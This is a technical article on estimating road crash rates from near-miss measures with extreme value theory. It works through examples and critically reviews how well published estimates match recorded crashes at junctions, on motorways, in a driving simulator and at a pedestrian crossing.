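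With block maxima, the analyst multiplies the crash probability per block, p, by the number of blocks, n, to get the expected number of crashes in the recording. Åsljung (2017), in *On Safety Validation of Automated Driving Systems using Extreme Value Theory*, expresses the result as a return period, the average time between events beyond a given value. For a total recording time T, the return period is T/(np). Eight hours split into 32 blocks, with a crash probability of 1 in 100,000 per block, give a return period of 8/(32 × 0.00001) = 25,000 hours.

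The limit theorem justifies the choice of family, but it does not determine the three parameters or how large n must be for the approximation to be good. It also assumes that the values are independent and come from the same distribution. Songchitruksa and Tarko note that even if all this holds, the extrapolation requires the process to behave smoothly enough for its tail to continue in the same way beyond the observed values.

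### A worked example

In *Selection bias in naturalistic driving studies*, Jonasson, Rootzén and Zholud applied the GEV distribution to the 100-car study, which recorded about 250 American drivers for roughly a year. The study had 384 near-misses in which a driver almost hit the vehicle ahead, but only 29 had a radar signal good enough to calculate the lowest TTC. Each near-miss served as one block, and the fit to −TTC gave a location of −1.21, a scale of 0.21 and a shape of −0.096.

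A crash is a value above zero, so the calculation starts by finding how many scale units separate the location from zero:

(0 − μ)/σ = 1.21/0.21 = 5.762

1 + ξ × 5.762 = 1 − 0.096 × 5.762 = 0.447

0.447^(1/0.096) = 0.447^10.417 ≈ 0.00023

1 − G(0) = 1 − exp(−0.00023) ≈ 0.00023

The estimated chance of a crash is thus about 0.00023 per event. Jonasson and colleagues multiplied this by the 398 events (384 near-misses and 14 actual crashes) to get about 0.09 crashes. Over roughly 100 car-years of driving, that is a rate of one crash in about 1,100 car-years.

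This estimate depends heavily on the shape. With the location and scale unchanged, a shape of −0.2 puts the endpoint at −1.21 + 0.21/0.2 = −0.16. The lowest possible TTC is then 0.16 seconds, so a crash is impossible under the model. A crash is also impossible for any other shape below −0.21/1.21 ≈ −0.174.

With a shape of zero, the Gumbel formula gives exp(−5.762) ≈ 0.00315. The chance of a crash is 1 − exp(−0.00315) ≈ 0.00314 per event, so 398 events give an expected 398 × 0.00314 ≈ 1.25 crashes. With a shape of +0.1, the bracketed term is 1 + 0.1 × 5.762 = 1.576, and 1.576^(−10) ≈ 0.0106. The chance of a crash is then about 0.0105 per event, or about 4.2 expected crashes.

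The next table adds what each curve implies for the near-misses themselves:

| Shape | Median lowest TTC | TTC that one event in 30 falls below | Chance of a crash per event | Crashes in 398 events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 1.14 s | 0.69 s | 0 | 0 |
| −0.096 (fitted) | 1.13 s | 0.60 s | 0.00023 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 1.13 s | 0.50 s | 0.0031 | 1.25 |
| +0.1 | 1.13 s | 0.36 s | 0.0105 | 4.2 |

The four curves have almost the same median, and the TTC of the closest event in 30 differs between them by only a third of a second. Jonasson and colleagues had 29 events, so the evidence for choosing between no crashes and four comes mostly from the one or two closest near-misses. A small radar error in measuring those could change the answer.

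The reported 95% confidence interval for the expected number of crashes, 0.07 to 0.09, is far too narrow to reflect the uncertainty in the fitted shape parameter. Raising that parameter by 0.01, from −0.096 to −0.086, would raise the estimate from 0.09 to 0.14, well outside the interval. With 29 values, the parameter's standard error is usually around 0.1, ten times that change.

Rear-end crashes do happen, so an endpoint short of zero means that either the sample is too small to estimate the shape accurately or the crashes have different causes from the recorded near-misses. The fit alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

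### Choosing a block or threshold

The approximation behind both distributions improves as blocks get longer or the threshold gets higher, but fewer values then remain to fit, so the estimate has a higher variance. If blocks are too short or the threshold is too low, the fit includes values from ordinary driving, whose distribution may have little to do with the tail, and the estimate is biased.

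In Songchitruksa and Tarko's eight hours of video, one-hour blocks would have given only eight values. One-minute blocks would have given 480, but many would have contained at most one pair of crossing vehicles, too few for the block's largest value to count as an extreme. They chose 15 minutes partly because it gave 32 values, just above the rule-of-thumb minimum of 30 for a sample, and partly because traffic engineers already count vehicles in 15-minute periods. Even so, some blocks had no PET below eight seconds, the longest they recorded. Their simulations suggested that estimates from a few weeks of observation would be about as precise as those from three years of crash counts.

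When a recording is short, analysts can keep the r largest values in each block instead of only the largest. This gives the fit more data without changing what the GEV parameters mean. But if r is too large, the sample will include ordinary encounters, as it does when the threshold is too low.

Peaks over threshold usually makes better use of the data, because a block with five close encounters can contribute all five. But close encounters often come in clusters. Songchitruksa and Tarko saw that short PETs tended to follow one another, perhaps because traffic was heavy for a while. Five values from one busy minute hold less information than five from separate days, so an analyst who treats them as independent will be too confident. The usual remedy is declustering, which groups neighbouring values and keeps only the largest in each group. The analyst must decide how far apart two encounters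 have to be to count as separate, and the estimate can depend on that decision.

Block maxima avoid most of this problem. If encounters depend on one another only over short times, the maxima still follow a GEV distribution with the same shape, and the fit adjusts the location and scale automatically. Songchitruksa and Tarko chose block maxima for this reason. *Freeway safety estimation using extreme value theory approaches* compared both methods on PETs from the same 4,189 lane changes.

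To choose a threshold u, analysts commonly plot the average excess over u for a range of thresholds and look for the point above which the plot is roughly straight. If the excesses follow a generalized Pareto distribution with a shape ξ below 1, their average is σᵤ/(1 − ξ), which changes linearly with u at a slope of ξ/(1 − ξ). For a shape of −0.1, the average falls by about 0.09 for every unit added to the threshold.

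The other is a stability plot. The analyst refits the distribution at each threshold and plots the shape and an adjusted scale, σᵤ − ξu. Above a valid threshold, both should stay constant apart from random variation. Analysts are usually advised to choose the lowest threshold above which both are stable, since that keeps the most data. But the estimates become noisier as the threshold rises, and two analysts can reasonably disagree about where the plot levels off.

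A developer assessing every new version of a driving system cannot inspect such plots by hand each time. Åsljung tested three rules for choosing the threshold automatically on data from human-driven cars. All three chose plausible thresholds, but some gave more weight to the most extreme events, which could change the conclusions. More recently, *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis* (2026) weighs several criteria to choose a threshold for BTN, using field data from Volvo cars. Automating the choice makes it repeatable, but the chosen threshold can still be wrong.

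After fitting, analysts check the curve against the data, often with a quantile plot, which compares each observed extreme with the value the fitted distribution gives for its rank. If the fit is good, the points lie near a diagonal line. The plot can expose a poor fit among the near-misses, though all four curves in the worked example might pass. Songchitruksa and Tarko point out that there is often no way to check the extrapolated part.

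*Assessing traffic conflict/crash relationships with extreme value theory* (Ali, Haque and Mannering, 2023) reviews more than two decades of extreme value models. The problems it lists as still needing work include how to sample extremes efficiently and what sample size is best.

### Adding traffic conditions, other sites and a second measure

The limit theorem assumes that all blocks come from the same distribution, but a junction at 8 a.m. differs from the same junction at noon. Analysts allow for this by letting the parameters depend on covariates, which are measured conditions such as speed or traffic volume. In a simple version, the location in block t is

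μₜ = β₀ + β₁xₜ

where xₜ might be the number of vehicles in that block, and the fit estimates β₀ and β₁. For the scale, they usually model the logarithm, which keeps σ positive. Songchitruksa and Tarko considered total traffic, the number of short PETs and the share of vehicles turning left, each counted every 15 minutes.

A small shift in location can greatly change the estimated chance of a crash. Suppose heavy traffic moved the location in the 100-car example from −1.21 to −1.11, a tenth of a second closer to a crash. The chance of a crash per event would rise from 0.00023 to 0.00063. An equal shift the other way would lower it to 0.00007. If half the events occurred in each condition, the true average would be 0.00035. An analyst who used the average location would get 0.00023 and underestimate crashes by about a third. With covariates, the analyst can avoid this error by calculating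 the probability for each condition and then averaging.

Adding a covariate improves the model's fit, if only by chance, so analysts test whether the improvement is statistically significant. They calculate the log-likelihood, a measure of fit, with and without the covariate and double the difference. If the covariate adds one parameter, a result above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The test only measures fit to the recorded near-misses, so a covariate that passes can still have a different effect on crashes.

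A single site rarely gives enough extremes to fix the shape. Bayesian hierarchical models address this by fitting several sites together. The location at site i might be

μᵢ = β₀ + β₁xᵢ + εᵢ

where εᵢ is how far the site departs from what its traffic would suggest. The model treats these departures as draws from a common distribution. A site with plenty of data keeps an estimate close to its own record, while the estimate for a site with few data moves towards the others. If 16 junctions contribute 30 maxima each and share one shape, that shape has 480 values behind it, and its standard error is about a quarter of what one junction would give. If the junctions in fact have different shapes, the pooled estimate will be precise but wrong for some of them.

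In a Bayesian analysis, the analyst starts with a probability distribution for each parameter and updates it with the data. This gives a range of plausible parameter sets with their probabilities, and each set gives its own crash estimate. Averaging these estimates can change the answer considerably, because some are much larger than others. If the four shapes in the earlier table were equally probable, the average estimate would be about 1.4 crashes, roughly 15 times the 0.09 from the best fit. Most of that average comes from the shape of +0.1.

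*A cross comparison of different extreme value modeling techniques* compares four ways of selecting extremes within one hierarchical model: block maxima, the r largest values, and peaks over a fixed or varying threshold. The data are PETs and modified TTCs from four junctions with traffic signals in Surrey, British Columbia.

Bivariate models combine two measures, such as TTC and PET, or closeness and speed. Each measure has its own GEV distribution, and a further parameter describes how far their extremes occur together. Write v₁ and v₂ for −ln G₁ and −ln G₂, which are close to the separate probabilities of passing each boundary when these are small. In the logistic model, which Jonasson and colleagues also used, the joint distribution is

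G(z₁, z₂) = exp{−[v₁^(1/α) + v₂^(1/α)]^α}

The dependence parameter α lies between 0 and 1. At 1 the extremes are independent, and as it approaches 0 they always occur together.

The analyst must decide whether a crash means passing either boundary or both. Suppose each measure passes its boundary with probability 0.001. The chance that at least one does is 0.002 if the extremes are independent, 0.0014 at α = 0.5 and 0.001 if they always coincide. The chance that both do is 0.000001, 0.0006 and 0.001 in the same three cases. Counting either suits measures that detect different kinds of crash, while requiring both suits questions such as how often collisions occur at high speed. The estimated chance of passing both depends mainly on α.

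Jonasson and colleagues used the model to test whether driving behaviour becomes more extreme as TTC gets smaller. They found α = 1.00 for the highest speed, time spent looking away from the road in a three-second window, variation in acceleration and braking, and distance to the left lane marking. For distance to the right marking, α was 0.93. They therefore found almost no sign that the fastest or least attentive drivers had the closest near-misses, though with 29 events they could easily have missed a moderate link. The one possible exception was a glance away from the road that overlapped the critical moment, but they could not fit the model for that variable.

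### Tarko's model of delayed response

Fitting a GEV or generalized Pareto distribution requires no assumption about why near-misses happen. Tarko, who co-wrote the Indiana report, later proposed a model that starts from the cause. In this model, a driver or automated system fails to notice a hazard, and a crash follows unless the driver or system responds in time.

Tarko (2022), in *Estimating the Conflict-Crash Relationship*, starts the clock when the TTC falls below a threshold τ꜀, which is too short for anyone to accept deliberately. If the closing speed stays constant, the TTC then falls by one second every second. When the response takes effect, the TTC has reached its lowest value τ, and the response delay is

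x = τ꜀ − τ

With a threshold of 1.25 seconds and a lowest TTC of 1 second, the delay is 0.25 seconds. The vehicles collide if the delay is longer than τ꜀, so the probability that a near-miss becomes a crash is the probability that the delay is longer than τ꜀.

To calculate it, the model needs a distribution for the delays. Suppose that in each situation the driver has the same chance of responding in every instant, at some rate r. The probability of a delay longer than x is then e^(−rx). Drivers and situations differ, so let r vary according to a gamma distribution, a flexible distribution for positive numbers. Averaging over it gives the Lomax distribution:

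P(X > x) = (1 + θx)^(−k)

Here k is the shape and θ the scale parameter. For n near-misses, the expected number of crashes is n(1 + θτ꜀)^(−k).

The formula is a generalized Pareto distribution with shape 1/k. Because k is positive, the shape is also positive, and the tail never ends short of a crash. The model therefore excludes the negative shapes that gave crashes zero probability in the 100-car example. This is an advantage if Tarko's account of response delays is right, but the model will overestimate crashes if the account is wrong, for instance because drivers become much more likely to respond as the danger grows.

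The threshold matters here too, because a driver may choose a moderately short TTC without having overlooked anything. Tarko (2018) argues that the estimates are unbiased if the threshold is small enough, and gives a method for finding such a threshold.

In slides under the same title as his 2022 paper, Tarko (2022) applied the model to rear-end near-misses from SHRP2, a larger successor to the 100-car study. He fixed θ at 1/τ꜀, so that the chance of a crash per near-miss is simply 2^(−k), and estimated k by least squares:

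| Drivers | Threshold | Near-misses | k | Chance of a crash per near-miss | Expected crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women aged 45–64 | 1.45 s | 47 | 11.257 | 0.0004 | 0.019 |
| Men aged 45–64 | 1.45 s | 56 | 9.885 | 0.0011 | 0.059 |
| Men aged 16–24 | 1.25 s | 52 | 7.040 | 0.0076 | 0.395 |

For the young men, 2^(−7.040) ≈ 0.0076, so the estimate is 52 × 0.0076 ≈ 0.395 crashes. This is about 20 times the women's estimate, although the men had only five more near-misses. Almost all of the difference comes from k, which depends on how long the delays were.

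When the data contain no crashes, maximum likelihood, the other standard way of fitting, estimates k as one divided by the average of ln(1 + x/τ꜀). For the young men, this gives 6.955, which corresponds to a typical delay of about 0.19 seconds. If the typical delay were 0.25 seconds, k would be about 5.5 and the chance of a crash per near-miss would be 0.022, almost three times as high.

Fixing θ looks arbitrary, and Tarko says so. He does it because the data cannot determine θ and k together. For short delays, (1 + θx)^(−k) is close to e^(−kθx), so the near-misses mostly reveal the product kθ. Take three pairs with the same product, at a threshold of 1.25 seconds:

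| θ | k | Chance of a delay over 0.2 s | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 14.08 | 34% | 0.0033 |
| 0.8 | 7.04 | 35% | 0.0076 |
| 1.6 | 3.52 | 38% | 0.021 |

A sample of 52 near-misses is too small to distinguish 34% from 38%, but the chance of a crash differs sixfold between the two. When Tarko tried to estimate both parameters by maximum likelihood, the estimate of θ was always the value he had started from, and the crash probabilities differed considerably between attempts.

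He then used a simulation to test how much a wrong θ matters. He drew samples of 100 near-misses from a known Lomax distribution, for which the correct answer was 0.441 crashes, and estimated k by least squares with various fixed values of θ. As θ varied from 0.385 to 1.155, the average estimate ranged between 0.39 and 0.67. Chance mattered more. Even with the correct θ, 90% of the estimates lay between 0.16 and 1.02.

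Tarko concludes that fixing θ is acceptable for now, which seems fair for samples of this size. But an automated fleet could record 100 times as many near-misses, which would make the range due to chance about a tenth as wide. The error from a wrong θ would remain, and the assumed θ would then be the larger source of error.

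## Have the estimates matched recorded crashes?

Songchitruksa and Tarko point out that crashes, unlike extreme sea levels or wind speeds, happen often enough for researchers to check an extrapolation against police records. They and others have compared extreme value estimates with the crashes observed at junctions, on motorways, at a pedestrian crossing and in a driving simulator. Some estimates were close, while others were wrong by a factor of 50 or more. But a close estimate is weak evidence for the method if almost any number would have passed the test, or if the researchers chose their model after seeing the crashes.

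### Twelve junctions in Indiana

The Indiana comparison concerns right-angle crashes, in which two cars collide while driving straight ahead on crossing roads. Songchitruksa and Tarko began with 16 junctions but dropped four whose recordings contained fewer than 30 PETs of six seconds or less. For each of the others, they fitted a model to eight hours of PETs and extended it to four years of daylight, about 2,200 times as long. They then compared the estimate with the police records of daytime crashes from 1997 to 2000:

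| Junction | Recorded crashes | 95% Poisson interval for that count | Estimated crashes | 95% interval of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87930 | 0 | 0–3.7 | 0 | 0–112 |
| 87905 | 1 | 0.03–5.6 | 0 | 0–291 |
| 87933 | 1 | 0.03–5.6 | 0.4 | 0–100 |
| 97920 | 1 | 0.03–5.6 | 0 | 0–0.002 |
| 87907 | 3 | 0.6–8.8 | 0 | 0–0 |
| 87915 | 3 | 0.6–8.8 | 1.4 | 0–44 |
| 97911 | 4 | 1.1–10.2 | 0 | 0–253 |
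| 87906 | 6 | 2.2–13.1 | 6.5 | 0–169 |
| 87909 | 7 | 2.8–14.4 | 9.6 | 0–657 |
| 97905 | 7 | 2.8–14.4 | 0 | 0–0 |
| 97903 | 7 | 2.8–14.4 | 387 | 4–1,981 |
| 97901 | 18 | 10.7–28.4 | 35.6 | 0–850 |

A recorded count depends partly on chance, so the test was whether each estimate lay inside the Poisson interval around the count. Songchitruksa and Tarko (2006), in *The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation*, reported that seven of the 12 estimates did, but by the figures in the table only five do. The other two are presumably junctions with one crash and an estimate of zero, just below the interval's lower limit of 0.03.

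This test is very lenient at junctions with few crashes. The interval for three recorded crashes is 0.6 to 8.8, so two estimates that differ by a factor of 14 can both pass. A guess of three crashes for every junction, made without watching any traffic, would have passed at 11 of the 12. The test is strict only at junction 97901, which had 18 crashes, and the estimate there of 35.6 was too high.

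Songchitruksa and Tarko also tried the reverse, checking whether the recorded count lay inside the estimate's interval. It did at nine junctions, but mostly because the intervals were very wide. An interval from 0 to 850 crashes contains almost any recorded count. At the three junctions where it did not, the upper limit was 0.002 crashes or less, but the police had recorded one, three and seven crashes.

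Adding up the junctions gives a stricter test, because chance matters less in a larger count. The 12 junctions had 58 recorded crashes, but the estimates add up to 440, of which junction 97903 contributes 387. Without that junction the totals are close, at 51 recorded and 53 estimated, because large errors offset each other. The estimate for junction 97901 was twice its recorded count and makes up two-thirds of the 53, while the estimates were zero at six junctions that had 16 crashes between them. The root-mean-square error, a measure of the typical error per junction, was 5.99 crashes without junction 97903. Using the average count of 4.64 as the estimate for every junction would have reduced the error to 4.85, though that average can't be known without crash records.

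Songchitruksa and Tarko offer explanations for the two worst errors. At junction 97903, traffic often backed up at peak times, and cars crept across one another's paths with very short PETs. The model treated these like the short PETs of drivers who had run a red light. Songchitruksa and Tarko removed the 20% of PETs in which a car had occupied the crossing point for the longest time, but the estimate was still 387 crashes. At junction 97905, where the estimate was no crashes in four years, it rained from 4 to 6 p.m. on the day of the recording. PETs grew longer in the evening peak, when heavier traffic should have shortened them, probably because drivers took more care in the rain. This may have contributed to the low estimate.

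Jonasson and colleagues reproduce a chart of these results that leaves out the 387. They put two question marks after the conclusion that near-misses resemble real crashes.

Songchitruksa and Tarko blame the wide intervals mainly on the short recordings. Their simulations suggested that a few weeks of recording would be enough, but they drew the simulated PETs from a distribution they had constrained to give the recorded number of crashes. The simulations therefore show how quickly random error shrinks if the tail of the PETs gives the true crash rate. A longer recording would include more typical weather, but it would not separate queues from red-light running.

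### Longer recordings and other kinds of event

A much longer recording comes from north-eastern Italy, where microwave radars measured every passing vehicle at 19 points on the motorway for a year. Orsini and Gecchele, in *Large-scale road safety evaluation using extreme value theory*, calculated the TTC between each vehicle and the one ahead of it and estimated the annual number of rear-end crashes. The recorded number lay inside the 95% interval of the estimate at about 90% of the points, with both block maxima and peaks over threshold. Orsini (2022), in *A conflict-based approach for road safety analysis*, adds that the radar data came from 2013 and the crash counts from 2011, 2012 and 2014 to 2016.

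This is better evidence than the Indiana study provides. If the intervals were exactly right, about 18 of the 19 points should pass, and 17 could easily occur by chance. A year of data also covers every season and kind of weather. Orsini and Gecchele found in *Transferability and seasonality in extreme value theory applications to road safety* that estimates from one short, continuous period could be far too high or far too low. But a model fitted to several similar stretches of motorway worked very well on others like them.

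A radar measures traffic at a point, while crashes happen along a length of road. Orsini compared each estimate with the crashes in a 500-metre segment. A one-kilometre segment would have had roughly twice as many crashes, but the estimate would have been the same. Extreme value theory gives no basis for choosing the length, so the estimates agree with recorded crashes only for segments of about 500 metres. This is a serious problem for the claim that the method gives the actual number of crashes, though it matters little when comparing one stretch of motorway with another.

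The Michigan comparison was between two different events. In *Development of analysis methods using recent data*, Gordon, Kostyniuk and colleagues studied cars that leave the road, using the time to edge crossing, which is the number of seconds until a car crosses the edge of the road if its motion does not change. The published chapter, the National Academies' *Extreme Value Analysis*, describes 117 drives by 43 people over the same 2.3 miles of freeway near Ann Arbor. The researchers fitted a GEV distribution to the lowest value from each drive and extended it to zero, which gave one road departure in about 2 million drives. With 65,755 vehicles using the road each day, that is one departure every 30 days, or about 12 a year.

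This stretch of freeway had nine road-departure crashes from 2001 to 2005, or 1.8 a year. Its shoulders were 12 feet wide, so a driver who crossed the edge could often steer back without hitting anything. Gordon and colleagues divided the 1.8 crashes a year by the estimated 12 departures a year and concluded that about 15% of departures ended in a crash. They called the data sparse and the calculation not definitive, but the result very reasonable.

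Almost any estimate would have looked reasonable, because nobody had counted the actual departures. An estimate of 120 departures a year would have implied that 1.5% ended in a crash, and an estimate of 3 that 60% did. Only an estimate clearly below 1.8 would have been inconsistent with the 1.8 crashes recorded per year. A proper test would need a count of departures, perhaps from sensors along the shoulder. It would also need data from more than 117 drives, because a departure that happens once in 2 million drives is about 17,000 times rarer than an event that happens once in 117.

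Short recordings were a problem on other freeways too. In *Freeway safety estimation using extreme value theory approaches*, Zheng, Ismail and Meng observed each of 29 freeway segments for about three hours and recorded an average of 144 lane changes per segment. Peaks over threshold used the data better than block maxima and gave more accurate and reliable estimates. The estimated crash numbers still varied so widely that Zheng and colleagues recommended not using them to judge a road's safety. They preferred the return level, the value of the surrogate measure that traffic is expected to pass once, on average, in a given time.

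### Choosing a model with the crash count in view

A researcher who knows the number of crashes can change the threshold, blocks or covariates until the estimate matches it, even if the crash count is never entered into the model. A fair test therefore requires choosing all three before seeing the crash count.

Farah and Azevedo (2017), in *Safety analysis of passing maneuvers using extreme value theory*, provide both kinds of test. They used a driving simulator, which records every collision, so there are no unreported crashes. A hundred volunteers drove on simulated two-lane rural roads and overtook slower cars in the face of oncoming traffic. They completed 1,287 overtaking manoeuvres, of which nine ended in a head-on collision. Farah and Azevedo left out the nine, fitted their models to the TTC with the oncoming car at the end of each remaining manoeuvre, and estimated the chance of a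 collision. They then ran a second experiment with 100 other drivers, who overtook 562 times and also had nine collisions. The next table converts their probabilities into expected collisions:

| Model | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Block maxima | 8.4 | 3.0 |
| Block maxima with covariates | 9.0 | 3.4 |
| Peaks over threshold, 1.5 s | 0.6 | – |
| Peaks over threshold, 1.0 s | 1.4 | – |
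| Peaks over threshold, 0.5 s | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| Peaks over threshold, 0.25 s | 8.1 | – |
| Peaks over threshold, 0.5 s, with covariates | 9.2 | 16.3 |
| Actual collisions | 9 | 9 |

The block maxima estimate of 8.4 collisions is one of the best results for the method. Farah and Azevedo treated each manoeuvre as a block and kept the 463 manoeuvres with a TTC below 1.5 seconds. They tried other cut-offs but chose this one because it gave the best fit and agreed with earlier research. Their 95% interval, which corresponds to 8.4 to 8.6 collisions, is much too narrow. Moving the shape parameter alone by one standard error in either direction would give estimates from about 4 to 14.

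The threshold estimates are less convincing. The stability plots were fairly level between 0.5 and 1.1 seconds, so an analyst who did not know the number of collisions would probably have chosen a threshold in that range. The two thresholds Farah and Azevedo tried there gave 3.1 and 1.4 collisions, between a third and a sixth of the true number. They took the actual collision rate as a sign that 0.25 seconds was the suitable threshold, but noted that the parameters were unstable there. The fitted shape parameters were also around −0.7, and the usual fitting method is generally unreliable below −0.5.

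Farah and Azevedo applied the models from the first experiment to the second without refitting them to the new near-misses. Three of the four models predicted fewer than four collisions, below the Poisson interval of 4.1 to 17.1 around the actual nine. The fourth predicted 16.3, within the interval. The lack of refitting made this a severe test, because the scenarios had changed. Speeds and gaps varied at random instead of taking a few fixed values, and the drivers' closest encounters were closer than before. For the simple block maxima model, Farah and Azevedo multiplied the 166 new near-misses by the old probability of 0.0179, much as earlier researchers had multiplied near-misses by a fixed crashes-per-conflict ratio. That probability did not transfer to the second experiment, but a new fit might have done better.

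An apparently perfect match came from Athens. Kalantari, Chaudhry and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Extreme Value Theory Framework for Adaptive Pedestrian Crash Risk Estimation*, used four hours of video from one crossing with traffic signals. After removing clustered and unsuitable events, they had 2,348 encounters between pedestrians and vehicles, of which 54 had a TTC below about one second. They fitted four models:

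| Model | Estimated risk per encounter | Crashes per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block maxima | 0.069 | 1.903 | 0.519–4.873 |
| Peaks over threshold | 0.021 | 0.572 | 0.156–1.466 |
| Peaks over threshold, Bayesian | 0.021 | 0.571 | 0.156–1.463 |
| More flexible tail model | 0.006 | 0.169 | 0.046–0.433 |
| Recorded crashes | – | 0.571 | 0.156–1.463 |

The Bayesian estimate and both ends of its interval match the recorded crash rate and its interval to three decimal places. The recorded figures are what four crashes in seven years would give. There is no reason to expect an interval based on 54 near-misses to match one based on four crashes. Each of the other models' intervals is the recorded interval multiplied by a constant. With block maxima, for example, the estimate and both limits are about 3.3 times the recorded ones.

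Kalantari and colleagues convert risk into crashes per year by what they call anchor calibration, but they don't name the anchor. It is almost certainly the crash record itself, in which case the estimates match the record because they were scaled to it. Without the conversion, the risk could not have matched the record. If 0.021 were the chance of a collision per encounter, the 2,348 encounters would have produced about 49 collisions in four hours. The ratios between the models are still informative, but the agreement with the crash record is not evidence that the method works.

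The Indiana study is a milder case. Songchitruksa and Tarko did not use crash counts to fit their models, but they knew that the early versions gave too few crashes and kept looking for improvements. They filtered out some PETs and then added covariates. These changes improved the fit to the near-misses, so they were not arbitrary. But the researchers might have stopped looking if the first models had given the right number of crashes.

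A similar problem arises when researchers compare many models with crash records from the same few junctions, because the best model will usually look more accurate than it would at a new junction. *A cross comparison of different extreme value modeling techniques*, which used four junctions, found that a threshold that varies with conditions gave more accurate crash estimates than a fixed one. For single surrogate measures, whether block maxima or peaks over threshold did better depended on the measure. The most accurate model combined two measures with a varying threshold. To find out how accurate that model is, someone would have to apply it unchanged to new junctions.

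### Calibration and ranking

Badly calibrated estimates can still rank junctions correctly by crash rate. That ranking is enough for a highway agency choosing which three junctions to rebuild, but stating a crash rate requires calibration.

Without junction 97903, the Indiana estimates have a correlation of 0.93 with the recorded crashes, which Songchitruksa and Tarko call very promising. But that figure depends on junction 97901, and leaving it out as well lowers the correlation to 0.64. With both junctions included, the correlation is only 0.22. The rank correlation for all 12 junctions is about 0.65. It compares only the order of the junctions, so the size of the 387 does not distort it. The order of the estimates is therefore useful, even though the numbers are often wrong.

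Return levels are meant to solve part of this problem by ranking junctions that have the same crash estimate. Six Indiana junctions have an estimate of zero crashes, but each has a different four-year return level. Across all 12 junctions, return levels had a correlation of 0.63 with recorded crashes, and the one for junction 97903 was not absurd. They did not help to rank the six junctions with estimates of zero, however. The two with the safest return levels had three and seven recorded crashes, while a junction with none had a more dangerous return level than either. Return levels are also measured in seconds and cannot be converted into crash rates, so their calibration cannot be tested.

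Orsini found stronger evidence that near-misses can help distinguish dangerous conditions from safe ones. He divided the motorway data into five-minute intervals and called an interval unsafe if it had at least three near-misses with a TTC below 0.78 seconds, a threshold he took from extreme value theory. He trained one model to predict unsafe intervals from traffic volume and speed, and another to predict actual crashes. Neither model estimated how many crashes would occur. When he used both to predict crashes, the model trained on near-misses did better, probably because there were many more near-misses than crashes to train on. Its recall, the share of crashes it correctly predicted, was 11.8% higher, and its specificity, the share of intervals without crashes it correctly identified, was 13.8% higher.

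### Before-and-after comparisons

When engineers change a road, they may only want to know whether crashes will fall by a quarter or by half. They can record near-misses before and after the change, fit a model to each period and compare the two estimates. If the method gives ten times too many crashes in both periods, the error cancels out when they calculate the percentage change.

In the 100-car example, changing the shape from the fitted −0.096 to +0.1 raised the crash estimate more than fortyfold. The estimated benefit of a safety measure is less sensitive to the shape. If a change to the road gave every driver an extra tenth of a second, the expected number of crashes would fall by 68% with the fitted shape, 38% with a shape of zero and 26% with a shape of +0.1. The benefit is still uncertain, but by a factor of less than three.

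The error does not cancel if the change alters the kind of near-miss that occurs. If engineers had cleared the queues at junction 97903, most of the very short PETs would probably have disappeared, and the estimate might have fallen from 387 crashes to a few. The number of actual crashes might hardly have changed, because the queues had caused few of them. Random error is also a bigger problem, because the comparison combines the errors of two estimates.

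Kalantari and colleagues recommend their method for before-and-after studies, but their data come from one crossing that nobody had changed. Farah and Azevedo's two experiments come closer to testing this use, because the roads were similar but the traffic was different. Collisions rose from 0.7% of overtaking manoeuvres in the first experiment to 1.6% in the second. Both block maxima models estimated a slight fall, and the simple threshold model estimated no change because it assigned every manoeuvre the same probability. The threshold model with covariates estimated a fourfold rise, which was too large. However, each experiment had only nine collisions, so the true ratio between the two collision rates could be anywhere from about 0.9 to 5.8. The result also may not apply to a real before-and-after study, which would fit a new model to the second period.

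There are thus good theoretical reasons to trust relative estimates, but little direct evidence from crashes. That evidence is hard to get on real roads. To show at 95% confidence that crashes had fallen by 30% after a change, researchers would need about 73 crashes before the change and 51 after it. Even at the most dangerous of the 12 Indiana junctions, which had 18 crashes in four years, they would need records for 16 years before the change and 16 years after it.

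### Are crash records a fair standard?

Supporters of the method reply that problems with the crash records may explain a mismatch. Farah and Azevedo describe crash data as underreported and often of poor quality. Orsini adds that records may give the wrong place, time or type of crash. Songchitruksa and Tarko note that the records also cover a different period from the observations, so the comparison is fair only if the road and the traffic around it have not changed much in between. They had to compare estimates from traffic filmed in 2003 with crashes from 1997 to 2000.

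Underreporting can make a correct estimate look too high and a low one look correct. A TTC or PET of zero means any contact, including a scrape that nobody reports. If the police hear of only half of all crashes, a correct estimate should be twice the recorded number. The estimate of 35.6 crashes at junction 97901 could then be almost exactly right, and the estimate of 9.6 at junction 87909, which passed the test, would be too low. Songchitruksa and Tarko checked individual crashes against the original police reports, but the counts they compared with their estimates were not adjusted for unreported crashes.

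But underreporting can only explain estimates that are too high, so it cannot explain an estimate of zero crashes where the police recorded seven. It could explain the estimate of 387 only if the police had missed 98% of the crashes at that junction. Chance variation in the counts also explains little of the mismatch. By the reasoning that gave a limit of 0.58 in the earlier example, perfect estimates would have had a correlation of about 0.9 with the 12 Indiana counts.

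Poor crash records do not seem to be the main problem, because estimates have also failed where the records were complete. In the simulator, the estimates did well once but failed when the traffic changed. The 100-car study had cameras in every car and did not depend on police reports, but the estimate was 0.09 rear-end crashes when there were actually 14.

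## When do near-misses mislead about crashes?

In *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies*, Jonasson and Rootzén (2014) report a "severe discrepancy" between the estimated 0.09 and the actual 14 rear-end crashes in the 100-car study. They treat it as selection bias, which arises when the recorded near-misses differ in kind from the crashes they are meant to represent.

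### How the 100-car estimate went wrong

Twelve of the 14 crashes happened in stop-and-start traffic, but all 29 near-misses used for the estimate happened at higher speeds. *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes* (Guo, Klauer and colleagues, 2010) describes the same recordings in more detail, with slightly different counts of 15 crashes and 380 near-misses. The vehicle ahead had stopped in 14 of the 15 crashes, but in only 127 of the 380 near-misses. It was still slowing down in another 160 near-misses, but in none of the crashes. Most of the crashes were minor. Only four were reported to the police, and six involved no more than light contact.

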